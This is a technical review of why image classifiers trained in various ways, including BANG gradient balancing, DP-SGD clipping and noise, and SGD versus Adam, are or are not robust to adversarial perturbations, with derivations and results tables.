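In a linear classifier, the boundary does not stall once every image is correctly classified. Suppose two correctly classified images of equal length have logit margins of 10 and 20. The image with the smaller margin has a gradient about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as large. As the weights grow, the images nearest the boundary come to dominate the updates and push the boundary away from themselves, while images already far from it have almost no influence.

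But it moves very slowly. The error in the direction of the weights shrinks as $1/\log t$, so halving the error that remains after 10,000 steps takes about 100 million steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it. An image could therefore stay close to the boundary for any practical length of training, much as Rozsa and colleagues say.

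Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization:

| Epoch | 50 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |

The validation error kept falling slightly after the training error was almost zero, but the validation loss rose because larger weights make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes. The experiment did not measure distances to the decision boundary. The BANG networks trained for only about 13 epochs on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10, so slow convergence could well have affected them.

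There is a known way to speed up convergence. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, divided the whole gradient by its own length at every step:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\frac{\nabla_w L}{\|\nabla_w L\|}.$$

For a linear classifier with the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, they proved that the gap between the best achievable distance and the actual one then shrinks as $\log t/\sqrt t$ instead of $1/\log t$. At that rate, the gap at 10,000 steps halves before step 60,000. On MNIST, a two-layer network trained with normalized steps had a test error of 1.4%, compared with 1.91% for ordinary gradient descent. These experiments did not test robustness.

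Normalized steps resemble BANG, but they multiply every image's gradient by the same factor, so the images nearest the boundary still dominate. BANG leaves the largest gradient in the batch unchanged and enlarges the others, by a larger factor the smaller they are. For the images with margins of 10 and 20, a balancing strength of $\gamma=0.8$ reduces the ratio between their gradients from 22,000 to about 7. If a batch contains no misclassified images, BANG therefore gives extra influence to images that are already far from the boundary. In a linear classifier, this should delay the approach to the maximum-margin separator.

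### BANG as training at a higher temperature

If a batch contains a badly misclassified image, the largest gradient norm $K$ stays near 1. Such batches must be common on CIFAR-10, where the BANG networks misclassified about a fifth of the test images. On these batches, BANG resembles training at a higher softmax temperature, as in defensive distillation. The comparison that follows is original to this report.

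In a two-class linear classifier, the derivative for a well-classified image has size $k\approx e^{-m}$. When $k$ is much smaller than $K$, BANG changes it to about

$$K^{\gamma}k^{1-\gamma}=K^{\gamma}e^{-(1-\gamma)m}.$$

A softmax with temperature $T$ divides the margin by $T$, so its derivative is proportional to $e^{-m/T}$. The two expressions decline at the same rate if

$$T=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

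which is 5 when $\gamma=0.8$. Over the whole range of $\gamma$ in the BANG experiments, from 0.78 to 0.86, $T$ runs from about 4.5 to 7.

What does this do to the boundary? Let $x_i$ be a training image, with its sign reversed if it belongs to the second class, so that its margin is $w\cdot x_i$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the well-classified images change the weights by

$$\Delta w=\eta K^{\gamma}\sum_i e^{-w\cdot x_i/T}\,x_i.$$

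Now define $v=w/T$ and divide both sides by $T$:

$$\Delta v=\frac{\eta K^{\gamma}}{T}\sum_i e^{-v\cdot x_i}\,x_i.$$

This is ordinary training with a different learning rate. If $K$ is constant and the data are separable, $v$ approaches the maximum-margin separator at the usual $1/\log t$ rate. The actual weights $w$ point in the same direction but are $T$ times as long. BANG's larger gradients therefore make the logits about five times as large, but the boundary doesn't converge any faster.

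The effect is easiest to see with a single image and weights that start at zero. Let $s$ be the product of the learning rate, the number of steps and the squared length of the image. With the exponential loss and very small steps, the margin grows to $\log(1+s)$ in ordinary training and to $T\log(1+s/T)$ at the higher temperature. The table assumes that a second image keeps $K$ at 1, but it ignores that image's own effect on the weights.

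| Amount of training $s$ | Margin, ordinary training | Margin, BANG with $\gamma=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 38 |

The image's distance to the boundary is the same in all six cases. But early in the table, BANG passes the margin of about 17 at which the input gradient can become blank, while ordinary training never reaches it. This would explain why the BANG networks had so many blank gradients. It also fits the results that Rozsa and colleagues list for six BANG networks on MNIST, where FGSM's success rate falls from about 4% at $\gamma=0.78$ ($T$ is 4.5) to 1.5% at $\gamma=0.84$ ($T$ is 6.3).

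Nacson and colleagues showed that if a loss's derivative falls only as a power of the margin, gradient descent may not reach the maximum-margin separator, because images far from the boundary never lose their influence. BANG makes the derivative fall more slowly, but still exponentially.

In deep networks, the comparison with temperature is only a rough guide:

- At each layer, $k$ also depends on the weights of the layers above. An image's factors therefore differ between layers, and the combined update is generally not the gradient of any single loss.
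- $K$ changes from batch to batch. If a network classifies 99.2% of images correctly, only about 40% of batches of 64 contain a misclassified one.
- Training changes the features as well as the last layer, so larger logits can come with a differently shaped boundary.

Larger logits also cannot explain why the BANG network is stable under random noise on MNIST, so the temperature comparison leaves out part of what BANG does.

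### Why a larger logit margin need not mean a larger distance

Giving a correctly classified image more influence makes training increase its logit margin. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is approximately

$$\frac{m}{\|\nabla_x m\|},$$

the margin divided by its slope, and for a linear classifier this is exact. If training increases the slope as fast as the margin, the distance stays the same. If the slope grows faster, the image becomes less robust even as its loss falls.

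Training with cross-entropy can give even a linear classifier a needlessly steep slope. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, trace the problem to the bias $b$, the constant added to $w\cdot x$. Gradient descent treats the bias as one more weight, so training indefinitely minimizes $\|w\|^2+b^2$ for a given logit margin. Finding the boundary farthest from the data requires minimizing $\|w\|^2$ alone.

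Take one training point from each class, at $(11, 1)$ and $(9, 1)$. The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between them.

| | Weights | Bias | $\lVert w\rVert^2+b^2$ | Logit margin | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best boundary | $(1, 0)$ | −10 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit of cross-entropy training | $(1, -5)$ | −5 | 51 | 1 | 0.20 |

The second coordinate is the same for both points, so it cannot help tell them apart. But using it allows a smaller bias, which reduces the total. The logit margins are the same in both cases, yet the cross-entropy boundary is five times closer to the points.

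Multiplying one point's loss by a fixed constant $a$ would not change this outcome. For large margins, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and $a\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log a)}$, so the constant only shifts the margin by $\log a$, which becomes negligible as the margin grows.

Nar and colleagues argue that neural networks are prone to this problem because their features, the outputs of the second-to-last layer, vary in few directions. They trained a four-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes. With gradient descent and momentum, the features occupied a two-dimensional subspace. With the optimizer Adam or with batch normalization, 20 of the 84 dimensions accounted for almost all the variance.

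Their remedy, differential training, applies the loss to differences between pairs of points from opposite classes. In the example, the difference is $(2, 0)$, so the shared coordinate drops out. They proved that this leads to the maximum-margin separator for linear classifiers. But applying the same loss to a neural network's features did not produce a large margin in the input space. They think one reason is that the lower layers can turn a tiny change to the image into a large change in its features. Even the best possible boundary in the last layer would not protect such a network.

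A squared loss worked better:

$$\sum_{x,\,y}\big(w\cdot\phi(x)-w\cdot\phi(y)-1\big)^2.$$

Here $\phi$ gives an image's features, and $x$ and $y$ are images from the two classes. This loss is lowest when the difference is exactly 1, so unlike cross-entropy, it doesn't reward ever larger logits. On images of planes and horses, differential training gave 94.65% clean accuracy, versus 93.65% for cross-entropy. It also kept much higher accuracy under PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

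Vanishing gradients from huge logits probably don't explain this result, but both attacks follow gradients and can get stuck for other reasons, as PGD did against logit squeezing. A convincing test of differential training would need larger steps and many random starts.

### Gradient starvation

The closest support for evolutionary stalling comes from *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which studies how learning one feature can prevent a network from learning another. In its simplest example, a network with 500 hidden units learns to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line separated the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. A slight shift of the points made them separable by a straight line with a margin of 0.1. The network then relied on the horizontal coordinate alone, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training,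 weight decay, Dropout and Adam did not help.

The explanation begins like that of Rozsa and colleagues. Once the network can classify a point confidently from its horizontal coordinate, the point's loss is nearly zero, and little gradient is left for learning from the vertical coordinate. The paper proves a version of this for a simplified model, a very wide network whose outputs are almost linear in its weights. If the network has two features that interact during training, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

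Gradient starvation may also explain why BANG did so little when Rozsa and colleagues used it to fine-tune networks that had already been trained normally. If a network had settled early on a few easy features, changing the gradients later might not have made it learn others. Enlarging the gradients should have worked if the only problem was that images had stayed too close to the boundary.

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\hat y^2$ for each example, where $\hat y$ is the single logit of a two-class network. With $\lambda=0.01$, the penalty balances the cross-entropy loss at a margin of about 3.4, where the cross-entropy loss still has a derivative of magnitude 0.034. Correctly classified images therefore keep some influence throughout training. BANG is meant to achieve the same result by scaling up small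 gradients, but it allows the logits to keep growing.

On CIFAR-10, spectral decoupling increased accuracy under PGD from 30.1% to 67.7% at a perturbation budget of 0.05, with almost no change in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 14.3% to 24.9%. These figures are hard to trust without tests against stronger attacks, because logit squeezing uses much the same penalty and lost nearly all its apparent robustness in such tests. The curved boundary in the two-dimensional example is better evidence, because its distance from the points is visible in a plot.

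### Proofs that training can prefer fragile networks

Evolutionary stalling implies that training heads toward a robust network but stops too soon. But researchers have proved that in some settings, training leads to a network that is vulnerable to adversarial examples, even though robust networks exist.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and training points that are nearly perpendicular to one another. They relied on an earlier theorem about gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, the direction of its weights $\theta$ converges to a solution of the first-order optimality conditions (the KKT conditions) for the problem

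$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{such that every training point has a logit margin of at least 1.}$$

For a linear classifier without a bias, this gives the maximum-margin separator. In a neural network, $\theta$ includes the weights of both layers, and a small $\|\theta\|$ does not imply a large distance to the boundary. Vardi and colleagues proved that every solution of these conditions is vulnerable to a single small perturbation. Subtracting it from the points of one class and adding it to those of the other changes the network's prediction on every training point.

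An example shows why small weights can favor fragile networks. Suppose there are 200 mutually perpendicular points of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, with 100 in each class. A network can classify them by giving each point its own neuron, with a bias that keeps the neuron inactive on all the other points. It can also use one neuron per class, with weights proportional to the average of that class's points.

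| | One neuron per point | One neuron per class |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ | About 200 | 0.2 |
| Logit margin of every training point | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 perturbation that changes the answer | At least about 25 | About 7 |

The network with a neuron for each point is much more robust than the one with shared neurons, but the sum of its squared weights is 1,000 times as large. Training that favors small weights will therefore favor the shared neurons.

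The theorem holds for any network width and any starting weights. It requires either that the training set be small compared with the number of input dimensions or that few points end up exactly at the minimum margin. In experiments, the same perturbation also fooled networks on almost all examples from much larger training sets. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extended the theory to clustered data, where the trained network classifies nearly all new points correctly but is still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

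Both results describe the limit of infinitely long training. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a finite number of training steps on data in which each class consists of several clusters with perpendicular centers. It proves that each neuron's weights come close to the average of its class's cluster centers. With $q$ clusters in total, the perturbation needed to fool such a network is about $\sqrt q$ times smaller than for the most robust network possible.

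In this setting, the clusters of a class have nearly equal weight in the average, so the network is fragile even though training has not neglected any of them. Li and colleagues proved that labeling each point with its cluster instead of its class makes gradient descent learn a separate feature for each cluster and reach the best possible robustness, up to a constant factor.

They also tested this with ResNet-18 networks. Some learned to distinguish two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes, while others learned all ten classes and then had their outputs combined into the same two groups. The networks trained on ten classes were more robust to PGD, and an equivalent test on odd and even MNIST digits gave the same result. PGD was the only attack in this comparison, so the experiments support the theory less firmly than the proofs do.

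These results limit what any method can achieve by only reweighting examples. Multiplying each image's loss by a fixed positive constant does not change the constraints in Vardi and colleagues' problem, and their theorem covers every solution to it. If reweighted training ends at one of those solutions, the network is fragile regardless of the weights.

The theorem does not apply directly to BANG, whose factors change at every step and differ between layers. The BANG networks also had more layers and stopped training long before any limit. They could therefore have reached a different, more robust kind of solution, but evolutionary stalling gives no reason to expect one. The theory explains why correctly classified images might need larger gradients, but not why those gradients would lead to separate features rather than averaged ones, or to a gentler slope rather than larger logits.

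## Clipping each example's gradient and adding noise

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) shrinks each example's weight gradient if it is large and then adds random noise, whereas BANG enlarges the small gradients in a batch. DP-SGD was designed to protect the privacy of training data, but in early tests some networks trained with it also withstood gradient attacks. Later tests with stronger attacks showed that the most striking of these results were due to gradient masking. It is still unclear whether milder settings make networks slightly more robust.

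### How DP-SGD works

Training is differentially private if adding or removing one example hardly changes which networks it is likely to produce. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ and $D'$ two training sets that differ in one example, and $S$ any set of possible networks. Then

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\rho}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\tau.$$

A smaller privacy parameter $\rho$ means more privacy, and $\tau$ is a tiny allowance for failure, such as $10^{-5}$.

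Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, achieved this by replacing the average weight gradient of a batch of $N$ examples with

$$\frac1N\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|_2/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

Here $g_i$ is the weight gradient of example $i$. If it is longer than the clipping norm $C$, the division shortens it to length $C$; otherwise it stays the same. No example can then change the sum by more than $C$, so adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry is enough to hide any single example's contribution.

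Raising $C$ clips large gradients less, but it also adds more noise. The level of privacy depends on $\sigma$, the batch size and the number of steps, so the trainer can change $C$ and the learning rate without affecting privacy.

Clipping and BANG both even out the influence of the examples in a batch. The table shows each image's share of the summed gradient norms under each method, using the three-image batch from the section on BANG and leaving out the noise.

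| | Norm 1 | Norm 0.1 | Norm 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, or clipping at $C=10$ | 90.8% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Clipping at $C=0.1$ | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.5% |
| Clipping at $C=0.001$ | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| BANG with $\gamma=0.8$ | 56% | 30% | 14% |

With a very small clipping threshold $C$, every example has the same influence. Clipping then equalizes influence even more than BANG does, which should help if the theory of evolutionary stalling is right. With a large $C$, clipping changes the gradients little, and DP-SGD mostly adds noise.

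### An unexpected plateau

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that DP-SGD usually made networks less robust. When they trained LeNet on MNIST with $\sigma=1.3$ and $C=1$, its clean accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 99.1% for ordinary training. Under 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.1, its accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 80.4% for ordinary training. The average ℓ2 distance to the boundary, which they estimated by dividing logit gaps by their slopes, was 1.65 with DP-SGD and 1.97 without it.

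The private network also did worse on images with common corruptions, a test that uses no gradients. It averaged 74.7% accuracy, against 90.7% for the ordinary network. The gap was largest for changes in brightness, where the private network scored 27.6% and the ordinary one 96.7%.

But when Tursynbek and colleagues raised $C$, accuracy under FGSM leveled off at large budgets, and the plateau rose with $C$. They attributed this to the added noise. Earlier work had found that noisy gradients help very deep networks escape saddle points and poor local minima during training. Tursynbek and colleagues concluded that privacy and robustness need not always conflict.

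A plateau like this is also one of the warning signs of masking.

### Four kinds of attack on MNIST

Boenisch and colleagues examined the plateau using attacks that depend on gradients in different ways. They trained two small convolutional networks, a version of LeNet and a custom design, on MNIST for 50 epochs with batches of 250. The noise level $\sigma$ was 0, 1.3, 2 or 3, and $C$ ranged from 1 to 10.

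PGD's success rate also plateaued on the custom network. With $\sigma=2$ or 3 and $C=10$, it leveled off after about 10 steps at a budget of 0.3 and never reached 100%. On LeNet, the same settings produced no plateau, and the ordinary network was the most robust once PGD ran for enough steps.

They then ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 10,000 steps and the gradient-free Boundary Attack for 25,000. The table gives the ℓ2 change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed and the share of images that the Boundary Attack fooled with a change of at most 1 or 2.

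| Training | Custom: Carlini-Wagner | Custom: Boundary, 1 | Custom: Boundary, 2 | LeNet: Carlini-Wagner | LeNet: Boundary, 1 | LeNet: Boundary, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 1.20 | 19.1% | 83.2% | 1.21 | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| $C=1$, $\sigma=0$ | 1.41 | 19.5% | 65.2% | 1.11 | 38.0% | 71.3% |
| $C=1$, $\sigma=3$ | 1.24 | 26.0% | 74.1% | 1.01 | 40.9% | 76.3% |
| $C=10$, $\sigma=0$ | 1.38 | 17.0% | 71.7% | 1.12 | 41.2% | 77.9% |
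| $C=10$, $\sigma=1.3$ | 0.45 | 86.9% | 99.9% | 0.83 | 57.2% | 89.3% |
| $C=10$, $\sigma=2$ | 0.29 | 98.3% | 100% | 0.63 | 65.2% | 94.7% |
| $C=10$, $\sigma=3$ | 0.50 | 93.6% | 100% | 0.15 | 91.5% | 91.8% |

The custom network with $\sigma=2$ and $C=10$, which PGD could not fully defeat, was the most fragile custom network in the table. The Boundary Attack fooled it on 98.3% of images with a change of at most 1, compared with 19.1% for the network trained with ordinary SGD. PGD had therefore failed to find adversarial examples that were close to the original images.

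Transfer attacks led to the same conclusion. The networks on which PGD had leveled off were the most vulnerable to adversarial examples made on other networks. Examples transferred most easily between private networks, and more easily from ordinary networks to private ones than the other way round.

Boenisch and colleagues then looked for settings that would mask gradients while keeping accuracy fairly high. They found three, all on the custom network with $\sigma=2$ and $C$ between 5 and 7. Even the Carlini-Wagner attack gave misleading results on these networks. With $C=5$, it needed a change of 1.34, so the network would seem more robust than the ordinary one, which needed 1.20. But the Boundary Attack fooled the $C=5$ network on 95.3% of images with a change of at most 1, and on 99.7% with at most 2. If 1.34 is an average, the Carlini-Wagner attack overestimated the true average distance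 to the decision boundary, which can hardly be more than about 1.1.

### Why the noise hides gradients

Boenisch and colleagues measured gradients layer by layer. The private networks had more gradients that were exactly zero, and in the custom network the share of zeros rose with $C$. The remaining gradients were very large, ranging from about −200 to 200 in the first fully connected layer, compared with −10 to 10 in the ordinary network.

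Large gradients can hinder PGD indirectly, because on a steep, uneven loss surface the gradient's sign at one point can be a poor guide to the loss a short distance away.

A rough calculation suggests that these extremes come from the added noise. With $\sigma=2$, $C=10$ and batches of 250, the noise in each entry of the average gradient has a standard deviation of $2\times10/250=0.08$. The learning rate was 0.05, so the noise moves each weight by about 0.004 per step. Over 12,000 training steps, these random moves add up to about $0.004\times\sqrt{12{,}000}\approx0.44$. TensorFlow's default starting weights for the custom network's largest layer are no bigger than about 0.1, so the noise alone could make the weights several times larger than their starting values. With $C=1$, the random moves add up to only about 0.044.

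Training reverses some of this drift, since random weights would otherwise ruin the network's accuracy. But large random weights can push the inputs of many ReLU units far below zero, where the units pass no gradient, and make the derivatives through the other units large. They can also saturate the softmax. The calculation does not explain why LeNet showed no plateau, so the architecture must matter too.

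### Results in favor of clipping

On the custom network with $C=1$, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed slightly larger changes to fool the private networks than the one trained with ordinary SGD. This held at every noise level, though the change needed fell from 1.41 without noise to 1.24 with $\sigma=3$. The Boundary Attack results were mixed. With changes of up to 2, the attack fooled 65% to 74% of images on these private networks, against 83% for ordinary SGD, but with changes of up to 1 it was slightly more successful against the private networks.

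The rows with $\sigma=0$ partly test evolutionary stalling, because clipping without noise gives well-classified images a larger share of the update. On the custom network, the Carlini-Wagner distance rose from 1.20 to 1.41, as the theory predicts, but on LeNet it fell from 1.21 to 1.11. The experiments do not show how much this distance varies between training runs, so these differences may be partly chance.

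Clipping may also have a disadvantage. In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) found that a private MNIST network had smaller input gradients than an ordinary one for most images, but very large gradients for a second group. They think clipping probably causes these large gradients, because it reduces the influence of rare, difficult images, which the network then never learns properly.

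### The case that private training can help

In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) argue that earlier researchers chose the wrong settings. They analyze a linear classifier for two classes, one more variable than the other. In ordinary training, the more variable class produces larger gradients, which push the boundary toward the other class. Clipping with a small $C$ gives every example equal influence, so the boundary stays closer to the more variable class. They prove that if the boundary ends up on the more variable class's side of the most accurate boundary, the classifier is the most robust linear classifier for some perturbation budget.

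The theorem is correct but narrow, because it covers a model in which training adjusts only the bias and all the other weights stay fixed and equal. This model therefore cannot develop the random weights that probably caused the poor results in the MNIST experiments. The argument that clipping moves the boundary in the right direction also leaves out the noise.

Their main experiment is close to this setting. They took SimCLRv2, a large network that others had already trained on unlabeled ImageNet images, and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at three ℓ∞ budgets. The private networks have a privacy parameter of 2.

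| Last layer | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, tuned for robustness | 89.69% | 81.05% | 68.85% | 39.63% |
| Private, tuned for accuracy | 92.87% | 33.21% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, tuned for robustness | 94.29% | 79.79% | 53.56% | 8.14% |
| Ordinary, tuned for accuracy | 94.55% | 59.56% | 15.99% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 93.42% | 89.07% | 83.07% | 66.99% |

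The two private networks have the same level of privacy, but against perturbations of 4/255 one keeps 68.85% accuracy and the other almost none. This supports Bu and Zhang's point that settings matter, and it means that privacy alone does not make a network robust.

They tuned the settings for a perturbation budget of 2/255, where the private network's robust accuracy is only about one point higher than the ordinary network's. The 15-point lead appears at 4/255, for which they tuned neither network. Large learning rates reduced robustness in both kinds of training. At 2/255, robust accuracy fell from 81% to 27% in private training as the learning rate rose from 1/64 to 1/2, and from 80% to 42% in ordinary training as it rose from 1/16 to 2. Much of the difference between networks may therefore depend on how far training has moved the last layer's weights. A network trained adversarially without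 privacy was far more robust than either, though its clean accuracy was about one point lower.

All the attacks in the paper follow gradients. At a budget of 4/255, the robust private network kept 69.73% accuracy under FGSM and 68.85% under each of three iterative attacks. The listed step size for PGD is 0.1, which would be six times the budget if it is in pixel units. But Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, found no more adversarial examples, so a bad step size probably does not explain the result. Accuracy also falls to 1.2% at a budget of 16/255, with no sign of a plateau. Gradient masking therefore seems less likely here than in the MNIST networks, but only a gradient-free or transfer attack could rule it out.

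The advantage is less consistent when training adjusts every layer. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small images of clothing, private networks kept 67% to 74% accuracy under Auto-PGD at 4/255, while an ordinary one kept 53%. On CelebA, which contains photographs of faces, a private ResNet-18 and an ordinary one both kept about 1% accuracy under PGD at 2/255. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, the private versions kept 47% to 57% and the ordinary one kept 67%.

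### A check without attacks, and a newer theory

Wu and colleagues avoided the problem of weak attacks by using randomized smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the network's answers. If one class wins by enough, a theorem guarantees that no ℓ2 change below a certain size can change the winner. The method estimates the vote by random sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

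The table shows the share of test images for which the vote was correct and no change smaller than 0.25 could alter it. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, and the private networks had a privacy parameter of 3.

| | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with noisy training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.6% | 88.3% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55.5% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.5% | 3.3% | 41.8% |

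DP-SGD did better than ordinary training on MNIST and slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST. The first two CIFAR-10 figures are not very informative, since always giving the same label would score 10%. Wu and colleagues conclude that private training does not always reduce this kind of robustness, but is not enough to provide much of it. Adding noise to the training images helped far more. However, the guarantee applies to the vote, and an attacker targeting the network itself might need a much smaller change to fool it.

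*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, a 2025 overview, still describes private networks as generally less robust. Xu and Chen (2026) offer a theoretical reason in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*. They prove an upper bound on the loss of a two-layer ReLU network under attack. Part of this bound grows with the privacy noise and the square root of the number of training steps, as the random drift does in the calculation above. In their account, the network learns random patterns unrelated to the classes, and its growing weights magnify the attacker's changes. The proof does not show that every private network is more fragile, because an upper bound can rise without the loss itself rising.

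Their experiments don't settle the question either. Private networks with a privacy parameter of 3 kept 95% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at 4/255, but only 3% on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 58%. They report no results for ordinary networks in this test and used no gradient-free attack. The CIFAR-10 result is still informative, because gradient masking cannot explain such low accuracy.

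## The choice of optimizer, batch size and batch normalization

Routine choices of optimizer, batch size and batch normalization affect robustness. The optimizer turns gradients into weight updates, and batch normalization, which many networks use, rescales the activations inside the network. Networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) usually withstand small perturbations better than networks trained with Adam, and batch normalization usually makes networks less robust. But without adversarial training, CIFAR-10 networks lose nearly all their accuracy at perturbations well below the usual budget of 8/255, whichever optimizer is used.

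### From gradients to weight updates

Let $g_t$ be the average weight gradient of the batch at step $t$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. SGD moves the weights straight against the gradient:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,g_t.$$

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. With the usual settings, and leaving out a correction that matters only early in training, the update is

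$$a_t=0.9\,a_{t-1}+0.1\,g_t,\qquad b_t=0.999\,b_{t-1}+0.001\,g_t^2,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{a_t}{\sqrt{b_t}+10^{-8}}.$$

RMSProp, an older optimizer, also divides by the root of an average squared gradient but uses the current gradient in place of $a_t$. Without the memory and the tiny constant, both reduce to sign gradient descent:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t).$$

If one weight has a gradient of 1 at every step and another has a gradient of 0.001, SGD moves the first 1,000 times as far as the second, while Adam and sign gradient descent move both by about $\eta$ per step. BANG enlarges the contribution of images with small gradients. Adam similarly enlarges the updates to weights with small gradients, whether or not those weights help distinguish the classes.

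### SGD against Adam and RMSProp

In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained networks on seven image datasets with each of the three optimizers. The datasets included SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Caltech101 (objects in 101 categories) and Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes). They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a PreActResNet-18 on the rest, without weight decay or batch normalization. For each optimizer they tried many learning rates and kept the one with the best validation accuracy.

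The table gives average accuracy over three training runs, on clean images and under an ℓ∞ attack by Croce and Hein.

| Dataset | Clean: SGD | Clean: Adam | Clean: RMSProp | Budget | Attacked: SGD | Attacked: Adam | Attacked: RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 0.1 | 31.5% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.2% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 0.03 | 22.3% | 5.3% | 16.3% |
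| CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 90.7% | 90.5% | 2/255 | 21.3% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.8% | 61.1% | 60.4% | 2/255 | 5.6% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| SVHN | 96.1% | 96.5% | 96.4% | 2/255 | 49.8% | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| Caltech101 | 70.8% | 72.3% | 73.8% | 2/255 | 27.9% | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| Imagenette | 89.4% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 2/255 | 14.3% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Clean accuracy is similar in most rows, but SGD has higher accuracy under attack in all seven. It also leads at nearly every other setting. The exceptions are mostly at very small perturbations, such as an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 28.9% with RMSProp and 28.5% with SGD.

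Gradient masking probably does not explain SGD's lead. Sign gradient descent takes steps of the same size however small the gradient becomes, so it can make the logits grow much faster than SGD does. Adam can do the same, and large logits would tend to make networks trained with Adam look more robust to attacks on the cross-entropy loss. Networks trained with SGD were also more robust to Gaussian noise, which uses no gradients. On Imagenette, with a noise variance of 0.05, they kept 67.2% accuracy, compared with 29.1% for Adam and 28.3% for RMSProp.

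The optimizers do not always rank the same under noise as under attack, though. On Caltech101 with the same noise, RMSProp kept 51.3% and Adam 19.9%, the reverse of their order under attack.

On some datasets, SGD's lead is also no larger than the effect of other training settings. When Ma and colleagues added momentum to SGD, its accuracy at 1/255 rose from 47.2% to 56.4% on Imagenette but fell from 48.3% to 44.2% on Caltech101 and from 80.7% to 77.3% on SVHN, slightly below Adam's on both. They evaluated each optimizer at the learning rate that gave the best clean accuracy, so the results don't show how much of the gap a different learning rate would close. In Bu and Zhang's experiments, the learning rate alone changed robust accuracy by tens of percentage points.

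### Irrelevant frequencies

Ma and colleagues trace the difference to parts of the image where training hardly constrains the network's response. The discrete cosine transform expresses an image as a sum of cosine patterns, from smooth shading to fine checkerboards. Ma and colleagues removed more than half of these patterns from the training images, either the finest or the weakest, and accuracy on the original test images barely fell. A network can therefore classify well without those patterns, but if it responds to them anyway, an attacker can use them to fool it.

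To test this, they divided the patterns into ten frequency bands and added noise to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the networks about equally. In the higher bands, the SGD networks soon stopped losing accuracy, but the others could still lose a lot. On CIFAR-100, the networks trained with Adam and RMSProp were highly vulnerable to noise in the middle and upper bands.

A linear model with three pixels shows how an optimizer can put weight on a useless pattern. The three cosine patterns are

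$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(1,1,1),\qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,0,-1),\qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}(1,-2,1).$$

The data contain random amounts of the first two, with variances of 0.01 and 0.0025, and none of the third. The model has to predict 5 times the amount of the first plus 10 times the amount of the second, and training minimizes half the squared error. Any weight on the third pattern gives the same predictions on clean data. But an attacker can add the third pattern to the input. Once the model fits the data perfectly, its expected loss under the worst ℓ2 perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ is

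$$\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2,$$

so the most robust solution has zero weight on the third pattern.

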